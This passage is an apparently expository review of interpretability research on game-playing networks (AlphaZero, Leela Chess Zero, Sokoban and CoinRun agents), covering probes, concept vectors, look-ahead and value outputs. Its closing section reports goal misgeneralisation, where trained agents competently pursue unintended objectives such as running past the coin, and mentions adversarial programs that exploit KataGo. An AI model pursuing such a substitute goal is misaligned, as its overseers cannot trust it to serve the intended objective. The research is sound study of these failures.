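A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. Suppose someone trains a probe to detect when the enemy king is short of squares. In human games, this often happens when several attacking pieces are nearby, so a probe that only counted those pieces might be right 90% of the time. Testing it on new positions from the same collection of games wouldn't expose the mistake, because the same correlation would hold in those positions.

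The concept may also be present without affecting the move. The network could compute it for some other purpose, or carry it forward from an early layer and never use it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes only measure correlation.

The obvious remedy is to change the concept and see whether the move changes, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. Suppose White can capture Black's queen, which stands between Black's king and a white rook. Moving the queen off that line to safety also puts Black's king in check, so it changes two concepts at once.

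Another possibility is to change the activations instead of the board. Schut and colleagues did this using concept vectors, directions in the space of activations that each stand for one idea. They pushed AlphaZero's activations **z** towards a concept vector **v**:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{z}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{z} + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}\,\mathbf{v}$$

The numbers *α* and *β* control the strength of the push. The team tested the push on the Strategic Test Suite, which has 100 chess puzzles for each theme. When they pushed the activations towards a theme's vector, AlphaZero's policy network solved more of that theme's puzzles. Vectors that better separated positions with the theme from those without it also produced larger improvements.

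This is stronger evidence than a probe's score, because it shows that the direction can influence the choice of move in the expected way. It doesn't show that AlphaZero relies on that direction when its activations are left unaltered. To test that, one would remove the concept from the activations and check whether the program stopped finding the moves. A large change to the activations can also make them unlike any that occurred in training. When the team increased *β* from 0.01 to 2 for one layer, the score on a small validation set fell from about 59 to about 40.

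Lovering and colleagues combined probes with tests of behaviour in their study of Hex. For each pattern that Hex players know, they generated 2,500 boards on which to train and test probes. As a control, they scrambled the cells in the same way on every board, which kept the information but destroyed the patterns, and trained a second set of probes on the scrambled boards. They then subtracted the second set's accuracy from the first's. Probes easily detected ladders, a pattern that runs along the edge of the board, but did nearly as well on the scrambled boards, so their high accuracy was weak evidence that the network represented ladders.

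They compared these results with the program's success on boards where it had to use the pattern or lose. During training, the program with its search usually began to improve on these boards before the probes did. The search seems to have found the patterns first, and the network learned them later by imitating the search. So a program can use an idea that nobody can yet read in its network, and it can also fail to use one that is readable there.

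Gaps remain between the two kinds of evidence. The team didn't check whether the program misused a pattern on the boards where the network had failed to represent it. They also point out that every winning move in their forced tests blocked a chain the opponent was about to complete. A program might therefore pass by recognising that threat, although the tested program's scores did differ somewhat between patterns.

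### Early layers and late layers

If an idea guides the choice of move, we might expect to find it near the output. The evidence on this is mixed.

In McGrath and colleagues' study, some concepts, such as threats of mate, became easier to read with each layer. But probes for Stockfish's measures of threats and of material imbalance worked best in the first part of the network and much worse after that. Later layers may have dropped this information after using it to compute something else, or they may have stored it in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.

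Lovering and colleagues found that probes detected a pattern best in the final layers if using it would win the game immediately, but in the middle layers if the same pattern would only help later. They suggest that patterns that decide the next move may be stored closer to where the network selects it, but they didn't test this.

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) took its concepts from what people say about Go. The researchers collected 10,000 games with human comments and trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position would mention a particular term, such as *atari* (a threat to capture stones on the next move) or *ko* (a situation in which the players could keep recapturing single stones forever if the rules allowed it). The probes had some success with two policy networks, one trained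 by imitating players and one by reinforcement learning, and did best in the later layers of both.

Commentators may not mention an obvious atari, so these probes predict what people find worth saying about a position rather than exactly what is on the board. This makes the result more interesting in one way, because it connects a network's activations to the explanations players give. But commentators can misread a program's play, and a probe trained on their comments would learn to reproduce their mistakes.

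In a more recent study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that human concepts fade as a network gets closer to its move. They examined a 270-million-parameter network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). In the early layers, the most successful method was right about 80–85% of the time for well-defined concepts. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had usually fallen to 50–65%, where guessing would give 50%.

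They also tested whether the probes worked in Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start so that memorised openings are no use. Expert players labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. A probe trained on ordinary positions recognised knight outposts 83.6% of the time in ordinary chess and 72.4% in Chess960. For control of the centre, the figures were 77.2% and 72.9%.

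Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network depends on memorised patterns and that its later layers think in an alien way. The results don't fully support either claim. The abstract describes a drop of 10–20% in Chess960, but the detailed results show drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the type of probe. The drop could also come from the probe rather than the network. A probe that had learned to recognise something that accompanies outposts in ordinary chess would fail in Chess960 even if the network still represented outposts well. Training the probes on Chess960 positions alone didn't solve the problem, but there were only 40 examples of each concept.

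A simple probe's failure to read six concepts in the late layers isn't enough to show that the network thinks in an alien way. McGrath and colleagues found that some concepts faded with depth while others became clearer, and in Tomlin and colleagues' Go networks, human terms were clearest near the end. The choice of concepts and the type of network probably explain much of the difference between these results.

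### Finding concepts that have no name

A probe can find only concepts that researchers have thought to look for, so finding any ideas of AlphaZero's own requires a method that doesn't rely on human definitions. Schut and colleagues tried to develop one in a study released in 2023 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The procedure and results below are from the 2023 version.

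Their starting point was AlphaZero's search. In each position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and compared it with lines that it had explored and rated clearly lower. They assumed that the preferred line contains more of some concept, and looked for a vector **v** that satisfies

$$\min \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{+}_t \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{-}_t \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

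Here **z**<sup>+</sup><sub>*t*</sub> is the network's activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and **z**<sup>−</sup><sub>*t*</sub> is the activations at the same point in a rejected line. The lines were 5 or 10 moves deep, counting both players' moves. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the entries in **v** keeps most of them at zero. In practice, the condition must also include a minimum gap, because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it.

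For example, suppose the network had only two activations. Along the preferred line they are (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and along the rejected line they are (1, 1) and then (2, 3). The vector (1, 0) satisfies the condition, since 3 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2, so the first activation is a candidate for the concept. The second activation isn't a candidate, because the vector (0, 1) fails the condition at the second position, where 2 is less than 3.

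A plan can also be good because it prevents something. To find concepts of this kind, the team reversed the inequality and looked for a quantity that stays low in the preferred line. This problem is convex, so standard methods can solve it without getting stuck on a poor solution.

They tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. At the layer they used most, the condition held on new examples 99% of the time for the presence of a particular piece, 92% for the themes in the Strategic Test Suite and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. For pieces, as few as 10 examples were often enough.

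To find new concepts, they ran AlphaZero on positions from its own games where the finished program chose a different move from a version 75 Elo points weaker. They reasoned that anything it learned so late would be fairly advanced. This gave them 3,974 positions and a large number of vectors, but many of the vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

The researchers first filtered the concepts by whether another network could learn them. For each concept, they collected positions that showed it strongly and chose an earlier copy of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of them. They trained this student to match the finished program's moves on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They also trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games to measure how much of the improvement came from extra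 practice. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter tested for novelty. The team collected activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and the same number in human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the AlphaZero activations than from the human ones, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

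This second filter measures novelty only indirectly, by comparing the activations that AlphaZero's network produces for two collections of positions. It therefore can't detect when grandmasters know an idea well but rarely get to use it. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which makes them easier to reconstruct from those games. A concept that passes the filter is more likely to be unfamiliar, but only people can confirm that it is.

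### The queen on c1

In one of the resulting puzzles, AlphaZero, playing White, moves its queen back to c1. White's pieces are active on the kingside, the half of the board where Black's king is, and most players would continue there by capturing on h5 with a rook. The grandmaster who studied the position chose that capture and thought it was the only way for White to stay level.

According to Schut and colleagues, White can't break through on the kingside, and only AlphaZero's move keeps an advantage. They say AlphaZero plans to bring the queen to c4 and regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, with a rook going to e1, a bishop to a4 and a pawn to e5. They suggest that people miss this plan because they are already thinking about the kingside, whereas AlphaZero switches plans more easily.

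The search record supports most of this account. In the main line, White plays all three of the supporting moves over the next five turns. But the queen stays on c1 instead of going to c4, a rook moves in front of it on the c-file, and on move 43 White's bishop captures on c6. The queen does reach c4 in a side line. Black replies by moving its own queen to e5, and two moves later White's queen captures on c6.

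So "bring the queen to c4" describes only one of the branches. "Put pressure on c6" would cover that branch and another, but not a third, in which Black's rook moves to b5 and White answers with a pawn move and a king move. "Move the pieces to the queenside" fits every branch but is much vaguer. The concept vector is a list of numbers, so it can't be used to decide between these descriptions, which come from people reading the lines.

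One could learn more by subtracting the vector from the network's activations in this position and checking whether the network became less likely to choose the queen move. Schut and colleagues report pushing the network towards the themes of the Strategic Test Suite, but they don't report doing the same with the concepts they discovered.

Another of their puzzles comes closer to identifying a move's purpose. AlphaZero plays a bishop to g5, provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats to e3, where the grandmaster moved the bishop directly. The detour gives Black a free pawn move, but that move weakens the shelter of Black's king. In one important line, White later gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight, and the sacrifice works only because of this weakness. The team found that White is better in this line with the pawn on h6 but lost without it.

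That is good evidence that the bishop's detour is worth making because it weakens the king. The evidence comes from changing one detail of the position and following the consequences, which a player could have done with the program's analysis alone. The concept vector served to pick out this position and others that might share the idea.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four leading players took part: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They spent two hours solving them and then an hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same positions. They then had two hours for new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written comments showed that they had chosen it for the wrong reason.

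Schut and colleagues give the results as percentages without naming the players. The percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. Together they went from 13 correct answers to 24, out of 52. If every answer were independent and the two sets of puzzles were equally difficult, chance alone would produce a change that large only a few times in a hundred. Neither assumption is safe, because puzzles on the same concept are related and the team says that difficulty may have varied.

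The bigger problem is that the study describes no control group. Someone who spends an hour studying AlphaZero's moves will notice that it often plays quiet regrouping moves and gives up material more readily than most people do. They might then guess more of its moves correctly in any position, without having learned the particular concept. The experiment with student networks controlled for this by training some of them on random positions. Similarly, a second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions and taken the same final test. Without such a group, the result shows that strong players can learn to predict AlphaZero better from a few examples, but not that the concept vectors caused the improvement.

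On the other hand, the scores may underestimate what the players learned. In the final phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then played something else. AlphaZero's choice also isn't always the best one for a human, as in the position where it forces a draw by moving a pawn to g4.

Results for single concepts are even harder to interpret. The bishop's detour belonged to a concept that Schut and colleagues describe as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, with some tactics involved. One grandmaster scored 0 out of 4 on this concept before and 2 out of 4 after. Another concept was playing for space when behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles on it but missed AlphaZero's move in a later one, and the team concluded that this player probably hadn't learned the concept.

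The players saw only positions and moves, with no names or definitions for the ideas behind them. This is a normal way to teach chess, and it avoided forcing AlphaZero's ideas into human terms. But nobody can say exactly what a successful player learned, because two grandmasters could take different lessons from the same four puzzles and get the same score.

To describe the concepts in familiar terms, the team looked for statistical links between the new vectors and those for human concepts. The vector behind the bishop's detour had strong links to space and to recapturing pieces. A student network that had learned one concept also did better on linked concepts than on unlinked ones, so the links are meaningful. But the team found 180,609 of 625,681 possible links, or 29%, so a strong link to "space" is a clue to a concept's meaning rather than a definition.

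### From concepts to the objective

The closest that any of this work comes to the objective is McGrath and colleagues' analysis of the value estimate. They predicted AlphaZero's estimate *v* from a handful of human concepts:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c} + b)$$

Here **c** lists the values of the concepts, such as material and king safety, and tanh keeps the answer between −1 and +1. A large weight on king safety means the network tends to predict better results for the side with the safer king. It would do this even if king safety mattered only as a means of winning.

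Early in training, material predicted the estimate better than any other concept. As with the three-hour version of AlphaGo Zero that focused on capturing stones, we could say that the program wanted material, or that it wanted to win and judged its chances by material. The activations would be the same under both descriptions. Later versions of AlphaZero can't settle what the earlier one wanted, because they had different parameters, even though they took more account of king safety and mobility and so make the early reliance on material look in hindsight like a beginner's mistake.

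Schut and colleagues assume that every plan serves the best possible result rather than trying to discover the objective, and their method couldn't have tested this assumption. A vector that tracked the network's estimate of the result would satisfy their condition for almost any pair of lines, because a higher estimate is largely why the search preferred one line to the other. Finding that vector would tell us little, since AlphaZero already outputs the estimate, and it wouldn't show whether the estimate tracks winning itself or something that usually accompanies it.

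## Do the networks plan, and can the outcome they plan for be found?

Knowing which concepts a network takes into account doesn't tell us what it is trying to bring about, but finding a plan would tell us more. If a network represents a move several turns ahead and chooses its next move because of it, someone who can read that representation has evidence of an intermediate aim without guessing from the play. Researchers have found such evidence in Leela Chess Zero's network and in small networks that solve box-pushing puzzles. They have also found that Leela's network can work out a winning line and then choose a different move.

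Tree search looks ahead because programmers wrote it to. It is less clear whether the network itself, when it computes move probabilities in a single pass without search, also looks ahead, in the sense of using future moves to choose the present one. It might only recognise promising patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once.

### Future moves in Leela's network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela's policy network with the search turned off. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has 768 separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about one square at a time. A similar Leela network playing without search has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. That is far better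 than most amateurs but below the best humans, so Leela is superhuman only with search.

The team wanted positions that are hard to solve without looking ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a recorded best line for both sides. They discarded a puzzle as probably too easy if a much smaller network gave any of the solver's moves more than 10% probability. They also discarded puzzles if Leela's network gave any of those moves less than 50%, or if the opponent's reply wasn't fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

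In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each side's turn separately. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though the knight doesn't move there.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for example with one pawn added, in which the winning move no longer worked. Then they reran the original puzzle, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered version. If the probability of the correct move fell, the replaced activations had held information the network needed. They chose alterations that changed the full network's preferred move but barely affected the small network, so that the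 difference was unlikely to be obvious.

They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. Replacing the activations for the square where the third move lands, in layer 10, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands. This averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

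A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads, each with 64 × 64, or 4,096, connections. They also found that one head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries the information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Cutting the connection between those two squares lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

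Other heads connect squares that a particular type of piece can move between. In puzzles with more than three moves, the team cut the connections leading out of the third move's square, only in heads for the piece that would land there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while the same cut in heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use these heads to compute what a piece would do on a square it hasn't reached yet.

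Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. Leaving out a constant, its formula is

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(\mathbf{h}_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, \mathbf{h}_{t_1}\right)$$

Here *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>3</sub> are the squares where the first and third moves land, **h**<sub>*y*</sub> is the network's activations for square *y*, and *U* and *V* are matrices that the probe learns. The probe scores each square by combining that square's activations with those of *t*<sub>1</sub>, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Using the activations after layer 12, the probe correctly predicted *t*<sub>3</sub> in 92% of puzzles that weren't in its training data. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters was correct in 15%.

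The 92% applies only to puzzles that the network solves and that have a single best line. In a quiet position with several reasonable replies, the third move isn't settled yet, and no probe could predict it so well. Sacrifices are also overrepresented in the selected puzzles. The opponent's reply lands on the square the solver has just moved to in 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original collection. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

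Even so, this is better evidence about a move's purpose than a commentator usually has. A commentator who says "the knight goes to g6 so that the rook can mate on h4" is making a claim about why the network chose the move. Patching can test that claim by disturbing what the network stores about h4 and checking whether the network becomes less likely to choose the knight move.

### How far ahead the network looks

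*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves, again counting each side's turn separately. Patching the fifth move's square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's square had only a small effect, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. So the network appears to look ahead only to about the seventh move, which is the solver's fourth.

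How much a future move matters also depends on which squares the line uses. It matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the solver then plays somewhere else, and least when the solver's next move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. The attention head L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and a neighbouring head matters more when it doesn't. A hand-written search would follow all these lines in the same way, so the network must have learned something more specialised.

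On the other hand, the same pattern of squares has a similar effect whether it occurs at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. This suggests that the network reuses one method rather than applying a separate one at each depth. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

Jenner and colleagues studied only one line at a time. To find out whether the network compares lines, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which it gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as we would expect if it compares the lines. The evidence here is more limited, because the published results for each type of puzzle rest on 36 to 111 examples.

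### A winning line that the network finds and rejects

A network may contain a plan that it doesn't follow. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked at what Leela's network would play if it stopped computing early. The figures here come from a 2026 revision of the paper.

Their method is a version of the logit lens, a technique for reading a network's provisional answer after each layer. To see the answer after layer 10, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the part of the network that outputs move probabilities. Each shortened network can play chess. In a tournament between them, the version that used only the input rated 351 Elo, the version after layer 9 rated 1,055, the version after layer 13 (the second to last, counting from 0) rated 1,670, and the full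 network rated 2,268.

In some puzzles, the correct move was the network's first choice after an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

In one example, Black can win by sacrificing a rook with a capture on g4. The network nearly settles on this move and then drops it:

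| Black's move | Probability after layer 10 | After layer 13 | Final | Stockfish's evaluation for Black, in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes on g4, with check | 88% | 61% | 12% | +6.10 |
| Rook to f1, with check | 2% | 17% | 40% | −0.05 |
| Rook to h1 | 1% | 5% | 23% | −0.15 |

Either of the two rook moves that overtake the capture keeps the rook and throws away the win.

The look-ahead still seems to have worked in these puzzles. The third move's square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could predict the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But a middle layer may have favoured the correct move without any calculation. In another forgotten puzzle, where a queen capture leads to mate, the capture already had a 46% probability after the first layer. The early layers give captures higher probability in general, and this capture happened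 to be correct.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this by cutting the connection in L12H12 that carries information back from the third move. They used forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the connection removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, whereas cutting the head's other 4,095 connections did so in 9.8%. Look-ahead was therefore necessary for a fair share of the forgotten solutions. The true share may be higher, because the same information can reach the first move's square by other routes.

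To explain why the network drops the correct move, they measured what each layer's choices tend to do to the position. For a concept *c*, such as the safety of one's own king, they calculated

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

where *π*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*m*) is the probability of move *m* after layer ℓ, *s* is the present position and *s*<sub>*m*</sub> is the position after the move. If a layer gives 60% to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 40% to one that lowers it by 5, the result is 4. In ordinary positions, the early and middle layers favoured moves that make threats or expose the enemy king. The late layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This fits the forgotten puzzles, where 87% of the solutions involve a sacrifice and the network plays a quiet move instead 68% of the time.

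The team then shifted the activations after layer 13 in a direction that makes the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, which raised its score from 88.6% to about 92.5%. On the set of forgotten puzzles, the same shift led it to solve 71.7%.

They conclude that a learned preference for safety overrides the network's own solution. The experiment shows that this preference contributes, but 71.7% probably overstates how much it explains. Nearly all the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a general push towards aggressive play should recover many of them whatever the original cause. The push also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that the network had not solved after any layer, where there was no earlier solution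 to override. However, three of the four safety concepts worked better than expected if they merely marked captures, checks and similar moves, which gives the team's explanation some support.

Someone who took the rook sacrifice found in the middle layers to be Black's plan would have predicted the wrong move. A claim about a network's plan therefore needs evidence that the network's output still reflects that plan.

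### Sokoban networks whose plans can be changed

The clearest evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a much simpler game in which a single player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each stands on a marked square. The player can't pull the boxes, so thinking ahead helps to avoid a bad push that makes the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied DRC, a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. DRC carries activations from one time step to the next, so it can continue a computation while it plays. Its training was model-free, so it had no simulator for trying out moves in advance and no tree search. The researchers used probes to find plans in its activations and watched the plans form. When they altered the activations that held a plan, the network's behaviour changed. During training, the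 plans appeared at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra time to compute.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues report that a network forms plans that predict its actions about 50 steps ahead. These plans also affect what the network does, and they become longer and better over the first few steps of a puzzle. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walks in circles. The team found that this gives it more time to compute before it commits itself, and that training had encouraged the habit. An observer who saw only the moves would probably call the circling pointless, because the extra computation isn't visible on the board.

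Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a network of this kind. Its activations form grids, or channels, laid out like the warehouse. Some channels each represent a direction. A high value at a location in the "up" channel, for example, means that the network will push a box up when it reaches that location. At each step, the network extends the planned paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it.

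This account is much more complete than any given for Leela. It describes what the network plans, which activations store the plan and how the network drops a plan that can't work. It also shows where the plan is supposed to end, because the network builds paths backwards from the marked squares.

But Sokoban is a small puzzle, and these networks are not AlphaZero. Sokoban has no opponent whose unexpected reply could ruin a plan. The 50 steps also aren't comparable to Leela's seven moves, because many Sokoban steps just walk the player to the next box. The Sokoban board marks the squares where the boxes must go, whereas a chess position doesn't mark where checkmate will happen. Most chess games are also far too long for any plan in the network to reach checkmate.

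### Finding a plan and finding what ranks it

A plan shows a network's expected moves but not why the network selects that plan over another, which would reveal the objective. The erasing mechanism in Sokoban explains how the network abandons a path through a wall, but not which of two workable paths it would choose.

Suppose we trained one chess network to get the best expected result and another to win as quickly as possible. In the puzzle with the knight on g6, both should represent the rook arriving on h4, because checkmate there is both certain and quick. A probe could be right 92% of the time on each network without revealing any difference between them. Jenner and colleagues' choice of puzzles makes this problem worse. To know what to look for, they needed puzzles in which one line was far better than all the others, but nearly every sensible objective favours such a line.

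To learn which objective the network uses to rank its plans, researchers need positions where it represents two plans and different objectives favour different ones. Cruz's puzzles with two candidate moves are a good starting point. Researchers could collect positions where one line wins quickly with a small risk and the other wins slowly with none, then vary the quick line's risk and measure how high it must be before the network switches to the slow one.

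The late layers' preference for safety looks like a ranking of this kind, but it has two possible explanations. The network might put some weight on safety apart from the result, or it might have learned that safe moves usually give better results and applied this too widely. In ordinary games, both would lead to much the same moves.

Sandmann and colleagues could at least test whether the training rewarded safe moves in these puzzles. On each forgotten puzzle, they ran the kind of search that the policy network is trained to imitate, with the settings used to create the training games. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the sacrifice. Its choice in these puzzles therefore departs from what the training rewarded, probably because such positions were too rare to correct a habit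 that usually works.

### What the value network reports

The value network seems to offer a shortcut. Leela's network outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, so nobody has to search its activations for an expected result. The probability of a win minus the probability of a loss is the quantity that AlphaZero's designers wanted to increase. If the program chooses its moves by this number, we know how it ranks its plans.

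Without search, however, Leela doesn't use this number to choose its move. The policy and value outputs are both computed from the same 15 layers, but neither is an input to the other. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy output ranked first. In the example with the rook sacrifice, it gave Black a 97.9% chance of winning after the capture on g4 and only 0.8% after the move to f1, which the policy output ranked first. A program could avoid many of these mistakes by trying each legal move and picking the one with the best value, but that would be one step of search.

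The value output is also less reliable before the sacrifice than after it. In the starting position, it gives Black a 4.5% chance of winning and a 72.4% chance of losing, for an expected result of −0.68. One move later, after the capture on g4, the expected result is +0.98. A perfect player would rate the first position as highly as the second, because it could make the capture.

Sandmann and colleagues explain the difference with the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a position to the values of the positions that can follow:

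$$V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\,V(s_m)$$

The value of a position under a given policy is the average of the values after each legal move, weighted by the policy's probability of making that move. In the rook example, the policy gives the winning capture a probability of only 12%, and the weighted average is about −0.55, reasonably close to the network's value output of −0.68. Over all the forgotten puzzles, the average chance of winning was 21.6% when read directly from the value output and 23.0% when calculated from the moves. The value output therefore behaves like a forecast of what happens if the policy network chooses the next move.

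The value output was trained to forecast the results of games played with search, and search nearly always finds the winning move in these puzzles. By that standard, its average of 21.6% is much too low. The value output makes the same mistake as the policy output, probably because both depend on the same layers.

We therefore know which quantity the value output estimates, because training fixed it, but we can't tell from reading the output whether the estimate is right or whether the network's choice of move follows it.

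### What is left once search is added

Search makes the value estimates count for much more, because the policy network's influence fades as the visits add up. Sandmann and colleagues ran the complete engine on the forgotten puzzles and limited how many positions it could evaluate:

| Positions evaluated | Forgotten puzzles where the engine plays the correct first move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
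| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 800 | 97.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

When the engine evaluates only one position, it plays the policy network's first choice, which is by definition wrong in every forgotten puzzle. In these positions, "it prefers safe moves to winning ones" is a fair description of the network alone, but not of the engine that beats grandmasters, which usually evaluates far more than 2,048 positions.

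So the code mostly specifies how the complete engine ranks plans. It ranks them by estimated result, with a few additions that the programmers chose. One of these is Leela's preference for shorter wins. With the default settings, this preference can change a move's value by at most 0.0345, equivalent to turning 1.7% of games from losses into wins, and it applies only when the result looks nearly certain. In the self-play games that produced this network's training data, the limit was 0.2 and there was no certainty threshold. The policy network was therefore learning to imitate searches that favored shorter wins as well as better results.

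Reading the code can't reveal what the value estimate responds to. In 49 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, even the search used for training failed to favour the winning move. In most of these, the value output rated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search gave that move few visits. The search looked for the highest estimated result, as its programmers intended, but missed the win because the estimate was wrong. Stockfish could expose these errors because it evaluates positions differently.

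## What do altered situations reveal that ordinary games hide?

If two objectives have the same best move in every position that comes up, records of those games can't show which objective the program is pursuing. An experimenter has to create a situation where the best moves differ and see which one the program plays. This has worked best in small video games, where it is easy to think of the right change. In Go, researchers trained programs to search for KataGo's weaknesses, and these programs found positions where KataGo loses games it was winning. Such losses need careful interpretation, because a program can lose by pursuing a different objective or by misjudging the position.

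### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. Cobbe and others introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels. The coin always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end, and reaching the coin ended the level. The goals "get the coin", "go to the wall" and "keep moving right" therefore earned the same reward at the same moment, so the reward did not favour any one of them over the others.

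The team then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended objective in a new situation. An agent that gets stuck or dies has lost its competence, which is a different kind of failure.

Counting coins is a poor way to tell whether an agent is pursuing them, since an agent that just runs right will hit many by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a trained agent on 50,000 CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that randomly chose between moving right and jumping right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it avoided monsters better. Its behaviour in individual levels was more revealing.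 In one, it ran past the coin and then jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin still visible behind it.

A second alteration separated "go to the wall" from "keep moving right". Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Their training method also uses a critic, a network output that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and about the same whether or not a coin was visible. The policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, so anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

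In another of their games, the agent kept pursuing an intermediate aim after it stopped being useful. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. The equivalent in chess would be a program that keeps restricting the enemy king when this no longer helps it win.

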